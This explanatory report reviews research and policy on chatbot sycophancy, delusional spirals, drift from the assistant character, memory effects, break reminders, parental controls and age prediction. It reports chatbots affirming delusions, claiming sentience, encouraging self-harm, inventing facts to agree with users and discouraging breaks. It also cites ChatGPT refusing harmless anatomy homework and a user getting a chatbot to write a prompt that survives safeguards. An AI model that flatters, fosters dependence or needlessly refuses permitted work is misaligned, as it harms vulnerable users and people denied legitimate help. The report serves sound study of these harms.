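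Chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after messages that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot may also both talk longer and say they love it.

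None of these percentages can be applied to chatbot users in general. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how unusual 37.5% is. Two people's logs contained 48% of the messages, so those two strongly affect any percentage calculated over the whole collection.

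The labels may also overstate the rates. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the Gemini model found a match 49 times, while a majority of human raters found one 25 times. Accuracy varied between codes, so these totals can't be used to correct the figure for grand significance.

### How a chatbot's earlier replies shape later ones

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input it uses to write the next one. If it has already told a man that number plates carry messages for him, decoding another plate is the most consistent way to continue.

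Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same collection to estimate how strong this effect is. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model with four kinds of influence: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on itself. In this model, a delusional message makes later ones more likely by an amount that fades with each turn:

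increase in log-odds after k turns = β × e^(−λk)

Here β is the initial strength of an influence and λ is how quickly it fades. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, with an average β of 5.68 and a λ of 1.51. The chatbot's influence on itself started weaker but lasted longer, with a β of 1.25 and a λ of 0.27.

On these estimates, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply will be delusional by about 3.5, but by only 1.06 for the third reply. A delusional reply from the chatbot multiplies the odds by 2.6 for its next reply and still by 1.7 for the third reply after it. Because this effect lasts, the effects of several delusional replies in a row add up. Across the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. The other three influences averaged between 0.24 and 0.39 in log-odds.

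These are predictions from the order of messages, and no one ran an experiment that varied only the chatbot's earlier replies. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject would contain runs of delusional replies even if no reply affected the next. Moore and colleagues also found that another 100 messages of history raised the rate by about 4 percentage points even after they allowed for how often the chatbot had already reinforced delusions, so its earlier behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

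Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. With billions of messages a week, some bad replies are inevitable, and a chatbot that corrects itself in the next message would do much less damage.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Another possible cause is that the model stops behaving like the assistant its developer trained. A base model can imitate many characters, and post-training teaches it to prefer one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three openly available models from Google, Alibaba and Meta keep to that character. They did the work through MATS, a research training programme, and Anthropic's fellowship programme.

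The researchers had each model answer 240 questions while playing up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a prophet, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They did the same while the model behaved normally. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal behaviour, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis. Where a reply's activations fall along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character.

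Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, a user developing a theory of AI sentience mentioned that relatives were worried, and Alibaba's Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality."

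Conversation length mattered less to the drift than one might expect. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Emotional conversations may therefore go wrong because the user keeps sending messages that pull the model out of character. If so, a practical question could pull it back. In one test, Qwen had been playing a criminal and giving harmful advice, but after several requests for ordinary explanations, it began refusing some harmful requests again.

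The researchers also tried to prevent drift with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, the method leaves a position of 7 unchanged but raises a position of 2 to 5 by adding 3 units in the direction of the axis.

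Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing the models' general abilities, but that test used prompts telling a model to play a harmful character. The evidence on delusions and suicide comes from a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models hedged more and suggested contacting other people. The models were much smaller than those in ChatGPT and did not use reasoning. Lu and colleagues leave open how developers could use the method in a product.

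### Long histories and stored memories

Safety training may also fail to carry over to long conversations because it includes so few of them. Sterna and colleagues note that developers often train and test safeguards on isolated messages, and OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges. If this is the problem, even irrelevant text that makes a conversation longer could change how a model answers.

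Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this along with the effect of memory. They had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

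Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile of details about the student taken from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
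| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues also replaced the students' histories with unrelated conversations of the same length. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. These conversations contained nothing about the students, so length or irrelevant text must have some effect. Llama often produced nonsense after long inputs, and the researchers had to exclude those answers.

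Oddly, in three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. The prompt containing the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the personal details. If so, developers could reduce the effect by changing the instruction while keeping the memory.

*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 queries designed to reveal sycophancy, with and without stored memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, but an average of about 30% of answers still failed. The AI judge could see the memories, so it may have failed some of these answers for matching one by chance. Still, memory seems to amplify sycophancy in many models without being its only source.

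Neither experiment tested the memory built into ChatGPT or any other consumer product, and Jain's students were asking about ordinary quarrels.

Turning off memory also wouldn't stop a determined user from carrying a delusion into a new chat. One person in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations and kept refining it. The median conversation in the logs was only 14 messages long, so a safeguard that works only within a single long chat would miss much of what happened to these people.

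### Training on long conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI reported progress on long conversations. It built a set of test conversations from real situations, choosing ones where its models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The accompanying chart covers requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Refusing such requests repeatedly is important, but it is a different skill from continuing to question a delusion.

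The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 risky messages would have a 36% chance of getting only safe replies. Real failures probably cluster, since one bad reply makes the next more likely.

The problem persisted for delusions after the training. GPT-5.4, which came out months later, still reinforced them more often when Moore and colleagues gave it a longer history.

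### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI said it had also trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up within a conversation, and had introduced safety summaries to carry those signs into later conversations. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she plans to end her life, and on Wednesday opens a new chat with a question that looks harmless on its own. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about Monday's chat. ChatGPT can consult the note on Wednesday and answer more cautiously. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and separates them from the memory that personalises answers.

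OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the changes, and the same percentage gain can represent very different absolute changes. The table below shows the effect of a 50% relative improvement from three invented starting points.

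| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |

In the first case, ChatGPT would still fail most of the tests, and in the last it would fail one in ten. The starting pass rate can't have been higher than 67%, because a 50% improvement on anything higher would take it past 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limit is 50%. Either way, ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm before the changes. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 Instant must have failed at least 28% of the tests that ran across several conversations. These were deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate among real users was probably much lower.

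The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to respond too cautiously to someone who is in no danger, such as a novelist writing about a suicide. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes, which suggests that such mistakes rarely make everyday conversations worse.

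### What better recall leaves in place

The safety summaries are meant for cases where ChatGPT answers badly because it lacks access to earlier signs of risk, while the training on long conversations is meant for cases where it has access to them but fails to act on them. Training changes the model's weights, and a summary changes the text the model reads before it answers. Neither requires the user to do anything, so both can help people who would never turn on a safety setting. But a summary only helps if the system detected the danger in an earlier chat and the user returns while the summary still exists. It also doesn't carry over if the user switches to another company's chatbot.

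OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out most delusions. For example, ChatGPT's ordinary memory may have stored number plates as an interest of the man who decodes them, which would carry his belief into a new chat. No safety summary would add a warning, because he isn't planning to hurt anyone.

Extending the summaries to delusions would help with that, but the model would still have to disagree with him. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the user's decline in the 30-day test, yet never advised him to step away from the chatbot. The same can happen with despair. With a note that a woman has been suicidal, ChatGPT can recognise the danger in her remark that her family would be better off without her. But if it has also been trained to agree with people in pain, it may give her a hotline number and still tell her that she is seeing her situation clearly.

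## Break reminders and warnings to users

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that encourage users to take a break. The reminders don't change the model or its answers, but a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user can do less harm if the user stops reading. Laws in California and New York also require periodic notices on some chatbots.

### A pop-up with two buttons

During a long session, ChatGPT shows a box that says "Just checking in" and asks whether "this is a good time for a break". The box has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither label offers to end the session, and a user can continue with one click. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long a session must last to trigger the reminder, but it promised to keep adjusting the timing so that reminders feel natural.

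A gentle break reminder suits most of the people who see it, since someone who has spent four hours on a spreadsheet with ChatGPT doesn't need protection from it. But the people most absorbed in a conversation are probably the least likely to take a break. Suppose 10,000 sessions trigger the reminder, and 100 of them belong to people in a delusional spiral. If 20% of the ordinary users stop but only 2% of those in a spiral do, the reminder ends 1,982 sessions, only two of which involve a spiral. The company could truthfully report that about a fifth of users take the break, but that figure would be almost useless for judging safety.

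### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to show a notification at least every three hours to users they know are minors (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The notification must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill would have required "not human" reminders for all users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill defines companion chatbots as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots and a few other kinds, but the definition may be broad enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

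Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to notify every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. The section doesn't mention taking a break, although the governor's announcement listed the notices under "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

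On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The law deletes the state's three-hour reminder, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). From 1 July 2027, operators that admit under-18s must give them usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to an AI, but the law sets no interval for either. It also limits under-18s by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Operators that don't determine their users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

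SB 1119 sets no separate date for removing the old reminder requirement. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so the state may require no break reminders in the first half of 2027.

The new time limits are much stronger than a reminder because they work even when a child doesn't want to stop. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from discouraging breaks, claiming to be sentient or flattering a child excessively, which means changing the chatbots' answers. Similarly, New York will ban a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s from 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

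### Whether longer use makes people worse

People usually cite a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI as evidence that long use does harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

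The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. An early version of the paper reported small advantages for voice, but only after adjusting for how long people had talked. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

One campaign group cited this correlation in support of another California chatbot bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026). But Fang and colleagues randomised the voice and the topic, and let participants decide how long to spend with the chatbot. A man whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and been lonelier by the fourth because of the breakup. He would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had comforted him. Adjusting for his loneliness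 at the start of the study wouldn't fix this, because the breakup came later.

The random assignment provides a little evidence the other way. People given the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes of conversation a day, versus 4.35 for people given text, so the assignment raised use by about 40% without making outcomes significantly worse. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since the difference is less than two minutes a day and the voice may have had benefits that hid a small harm.

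The trial also differs greatly from the cases that led to the reminders. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so a three-hour notice would hardly ever have appeared. The main outcomes did not include delusions or suicidal thinking. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether changes over the month came from ChatGPT or from something like the holidays. A more useful trial would show break reminders to a random half of heavy users and follow both halves for several months.

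The evidence that length affects the chatbot is better. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, a longer history made models more likely to let suicidal thoughts pass without discouraging self-harm. But a break doesn't shorten the history. If a user returns to the same conversation after an hour, the model still receives all of it. A button that opened a new conversation would address this cause better than "Keep chatting" does, although stored memories could still carry over some of the old conversation.

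### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

The argument for "not human" notices applies even to users who aren't fooled. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York lawmaker Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a person anyway, and that an interruption can break into the growing attachment. Other users may need to be told that the chatbot isn't human. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, whose researchers said that reminders within the chat could help. One of them, Karen Shen, said some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. The researchers' suggestion is drawn from the posts, which is weaker evidence than a test of reminders.

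Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study media and health, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may fail or do harm. Campos-Castillo explained their reasons in an interview with Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*. Several studies have found that people who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to share more intimate details, which tends to strengthen attachment.

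They worry most about isolated users. Someone with nobody else to rely on may find it painful to hear every three hours that her one companion is artificial. Campos-Castillo fears that a few such users could become suicidal in the hope of joining the chatbot in its own reality. She points to two teenagers who regularly talked with chatbots before they died and had both written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems may have driven both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting.

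These are reasons to test the notices, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo recommend. They infer the harms from research on attachment and disclosure, so the evidence that reminders hurt people is about as indirect as the evidence that reminders help. The finding that users already know what the notices tell them doesn't undermine Bores's argument, because he was relying on the interruption. The problem for his argument is that the notices are infrequent. In the chat logs from people whom chatbots had harmed, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbots as sentient. At 40 replies an hour, a user in such a conversation would read about 25 of these claims between notices.

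A notice that ChatGPT isn't human wouldn't contradict a man who believes it is a newly conscious being. He already agrees that it isn't human, and may think that is what makes it special. Campos-Castillo describes New York's notice as adding that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which would come closer to disputing his belief. That line appears in a separate New York State Senate bill, but not in the section now in force. This harsher wording would probably do more against delusions about sentience, but also cause lonely users more pain.

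### How a rational user can reach 99%

The simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* is useful here because its rules fix exactly how much each reply changes the user's mind. The user is undecided between a true claim and a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the claims. The more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to voice it.
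2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the claim she has just voiced, and it can invent a fact if it needs to.
4. She revises her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

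A fact that supports the false claim is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if that claim is right as if it is wrong (60% divided by 40%). Each such reply therefore multiplies her odds on the false claim by 1.5, and each reply that supports the true claim divides them by 1.5:

odds on the false claim = starting odds × 1.5^n

Here n is the number of messages that support the false claim minus the number that support the true one. She starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

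| Net affirming messages | Confidence in the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 9 | 97.5% |
| 11 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

The researchers count 99% as a catastrophic spiral, so 12 net messages are enough. The simulated conversations ran for 100 rounds.

With an impartial chatbot, 60% of replies support the truth, so the balance of replies tends to shift towards it. Sycophancy makes each reply depend on what the user already believes. Suppose 80% of replies are sycophantic and the rest are impartial. While the user is undecided, 48% of replies support the false claim. If chance makes her 92% confident in the false claim, she voices it most of the time, and the share of replies supporting it rises to 82%. If chance instead lowers her confidence in it to 8%, the share falls to 14%. The chatbot pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans, even though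 it has no aim of persuading her.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, to check whether agreement, and not just false information, was responsible for the spirals. This chatbot caused some spirals, but the sycophantic one caused more at every level they tested.

A chatbot that can state only true facts is less able to sway the user, because sometimes neither of its two facts supports what she said. But when she voices the false claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one fact supports it (1 − 0.6²), and a fully sycophantic chatbot will pick that one. On these numbers, once she is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, true replies push her further towards it on average. A net three messages in favour of the claim take her past that point. Restricting the chatbot to true facts therefore makes a spiral less likely to start, but does little to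 help her once she is in one.

Warning the user also made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. The warning worked best against constant flattery, because the user learned to ignore the chatbot. Even then, her confidence stayed near 50%, which left her unsure rather than well informed.

Among users who had been warned, a truthful sycophantic chatbot misled people more often than one that invented facts. The researchers suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot uses selective truths. This is a problem for relying on warnings, because developers are also trying to stop chatbots from making things up.

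Actual users may respond to a warning less well than this. In the reviewed studies, some people who noticed flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted it and even liked it.

### What a break can change

In this model, time passes only when someone sends a message, so a break changes nothing unless the user meets outside evidence during it. If she stops at 92% and returns the next day, she is still at 92%, and the chatbot is just as likely to agree with her. If a friend gives her a fact against the claim that is as strong as one of the chatbot's, it cancels one affirming message. After 12 net affirming messages, she would need 12 such facts, or one piece of evidence as strong as all 12 combined, to become undecided again.

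A break can help real people more than it helps the simulated user, because people calm down, and the driver who has been awake for two nights may need sleep more than an argument. But a break helps much less if the person spends it alone. Eugene Torres had cut ties with his family, so he had fewer people to tell him that the universe was real. In the Reddit posts, users who had become emotionally attached to chatbots reduced their dependence most by building relationships with people.

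At one exchange every two minutes, three hours is also long enough for 90 exchanges before the first periodic notice. California's one-hour limit would stop a child after 30 exchanges, which is still more than enough for 12 net affirming messages.

Break reminders are based on the assumption that long, unbroken sessions cause the harm and that users will stop when prompted. The reasoning behind "not human" notices is that attachment grows because users lose sight of what they are talking to. Both measures change only what appears on the screen around the conversation. ChatGPT's pop-up works without account settings or a parent's involvement, but someone who opens the app for ten minutes twenty times a day may never see it. California's three-hour rule doesn't cover adults or teenagers whose age the operator doesn't know.

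Even if every user took every break, the chatbot would still affirm delusions when users came back. OpenAI would have little reason to notice, because a user who stops at midnight and returns the next morning still counts towards the return visits it tracks. The chatbot can also harm a user in despair before any reminder appears. Within five minutes, it may tell a woman she is right that her family would be better off without her, and she may then close the app while alone at home.

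## Parental controls and age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. The controls give parents some say over how their teenager uses ChatGPT and warn the parents in an emergency so they can step in.

### Linking accounts

The controls work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. A parent can invite a teenager by email or text, and the teenager has to accept. A teenager can also invite a parent. Each teenager can link to only one parent, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Either can end the link at any time. If the teenager does, ChatGPT notifies the parent, who can no longer change the settings or receive alerts.

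| Feature | Starting position | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | What ChatGPT says |
| Saved memories | On, except in some regions | What ChatGPT says |
| Study mode | Off | What ChatGPT says |
| Voice mode | On | How the teenager can talk to ChatGPT |
| Quiet hours | Off | When the teenager can use ChatGPT |
| Safety notifications | On | What the parent knows |
| Notice of unlinking | Automatic | What the parent knows |

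The content setting reduces graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only a parent can turn it off. Because it filters by subject, it probably wouldn't stop ChatGPT from agreeing with a girl who says her family would be better off without her, a reply that is dangerous but not graphic.

Turning off memory might do more to reduce sycophancy, since memory profiles made several models more sycophantic in tests by Jain and colleagues. But GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in those tests, so the benefit in ChatGPT may be small. Memory is also usually on by default, so a parent would have to know about the problem to turn it off.

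Quiet hours, like the time limits in California's new law, apply whether or not the teenager chooses to stop. They can keep a 15-year-old off ChatGPT at 2 a.m., but he can resume the same conversation in the morning.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Software looks for signs of self-harm in teenagers' conversations, and trained reviewers decide whether the concern is serious enough to alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification. The alert describes the type of concern without quoting the conversation, and parents can't read the conversation themselves. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, said parents should learn enough to talk to their teenager while the teenager keeps some privacy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death*.

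Human review can catch false alarms before they frighten a parent, but it takes time. Movieguide, a film-review site for families, reported that some alerts came up to 24 hours after the conversation and others never came.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) had testers pose as children on a linked account and raise seven kinds of risk. Alerts didn't always come, but those that did mostly came soon after a session. Physical harm triggered alerts most often, though only intermittently. Fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none, but OpenAI hadn't promised alerts for those. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, including anatomy homework, without telling the parent.

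In July 2026, OpenAI extended alerts to cases where it closes a linked teenager's account over violence, and in August it added eating disorders. The list of reasons for an alert still does not include delusions. A boy who thinks number plates are sending him messages could discuss this belief for months without triggering an alert, provided he never raised one of the listed dangers.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

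OpenAI can mistake a teenager who signs up with a false birth date for an adult. The company began addressing this in January 2026 with age prediction, a form of age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age). Character.AI also adopted age checks.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists several signals used to estimate a user's age, including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how use changes over time, and the age the person gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, ChatGPT applies its content limits automatically. The estimate can change, so an account may switch to the teenage version after months on the adult version.

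Age prediction can therefore limit what ChatGPT says to a teenager who has never linked an account, but it can't alert the parents, because OpenAI can't identify them from an estimated age.

OpenAI said in January that it would default to the safer experience when it was unsure of a user's age. However, OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users meanwhile get some extra content protections, but weaker ones than teenagers get.

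An adult whom ChatGPT has moved into the teenage version can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Some adults objected to the check as an invasion of privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

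### An example of the two kinds of error

OpenAI's age-prediction system classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, which also put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes staff worries that such errors would let minors into a planned mode with erotic content. OpenAI postponed that mode indefinitely.

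Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, including those 100 million minors, and wrongly places 3% of adults (an invented figure) in the teenage version.

| Actual age | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adult |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 88 million | 12 million |
| 18 or over | 27 million | 873 million |

Nearly a quarter of the people in the teenage version would be adults. OpenAI could make the system more cautious, but if that halved the number of minors it missed and tripled the number of adults it misplaced, 81 million adults would be in the teenage version, making up 46% of its users.

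Appeals correct only the misclassification of adults as minors. If two thirds of the 27 million misclassified adults verified their age, 9 million would still be treated as minors. The 12 million minors classified as adults would keep their adult accounts, because a 15-year-old has little reason to report the error. Complaints will therefore come mostly from adults, and a company that adjusted the system to reduce complaints would probably miss more minors.

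The 12% figure dates from early 2026, so the current rate may be better. It is also an average, and 17-year-olds are presumably harder to tell from adults than 13-year-olds are.

### How many families use the controls

Figures on how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts are hard to find. The Family Online Safety Institute found that 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device. The share may be lower for ChatGPT, because a parent has to set up separate controls and the teenager has to agree to them.

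Many parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots, so they don't know there is anything to control. In a fall 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said theirs did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. Pew also reported that 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots and 12% had sought emotional support or advice from one. Even if every parent who said yes was right, about a fifth of the teenage users (13 of every 64) had a parent who didn't know.

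Teenagers can also get around the controls without ending the link. Experts told Consumer Reports that a teenager can open a second account with another email address, use ChatGPT without logging in, or write prompts that get past its restrictions. ChatGPT notifies the parent when a teenager ends the link but not when the teenager opens a second account, so the parent may go on believing that the alerts work.

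### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these protections with new study tools in ChatGPT for Teens, which it turns on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also sets rules against ChatGPT talking like a romantic partner, making teenagers emotionally dependent on it, or presenting itself as conscious or able to feel. These rules address the causes of validation failures more directly than a filter for graphic content does.

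Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, and it repeated many of the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an unacceptable risk. In OpenAI's 2025 announcement, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the original controls "a good starting point." He later told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the teenage version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the previous version.

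Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The four alerts that parents did receive were all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That would also explain why only older accounts produced alerts. But Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers also saw failures well after that window. The delay is also a weakness, since a parent may link accounts because a child seems to be in trouble that evening.

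Age prediction did no better. Over a week, testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply, but all the accounts remained adult accounts.

OpenAI said it deliberately relies on several signals, and there are good reasons not to reclassify an account over one sentence that might be a joke or part of a story. A week is also shorter than the two weeks OpenAI says it may need, and adult testers may not have logged in at the hours a child would. Still, ChatGPT could answer a self-described 13-year-old more carefully without first reclassifying the account.

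On prompts that clinicians had marked as needing a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, though ChatGPT more often suggested talking to a trusted adult.

OpenAI said its larger dataset showed hotlines appearing more often for under-18s. Both this and the decline the institute found could be true, because OpenAI's number would also rise if more teenagers in crisis used ChatGPT. The institute avoided that problem by repeating the same prompts, but it can't show that the teenage version caused the decline, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same weeks.

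In one test, a supposed teenager wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This reply seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence, but a filter for violent or sexual content would not remove it.

### What supervision can prevent

Parental controls are designed for minors who have an involved parent and a linked account, and for harm that comes from unsuitable content or a lack of supervision. Some controls change ChatGPT's replies, while quiet hours and alerts work outside the conversation. Age prediction extends the changes in replies, but not quiet hours or alerts, to teenagers who haven't linked an account.

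Parents can receive alerts only if their accounts are linked to their teenagers' accounts, and this requirement may limit the alerts more than detection errors do. Suppose 1,000 teenagers on ChatGPT are in a suicidal crisis and a quarter of them have linked accounts. If OpenAI detects and confirms 80% of those cases, and 90% of the parents see the alert in time, 180 teenagers get help from a parent. Perfect detection would raise that to 225, while doubling the number of linked accounts would raise it to 360. These numbers are invented, and the result would be different if most families had already linked their accounts.

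Even if parental controls worked perfectly, they would do nothing for adults, who have only a separate, optional alert feature, and they would not alert anyone about a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's. An alert could make things worse for a teenager whose parent is violent, even though it leaves out the conversation. That teenager may therefore refuse to link accounts, or stop confiding in ChatGPT after linking them.

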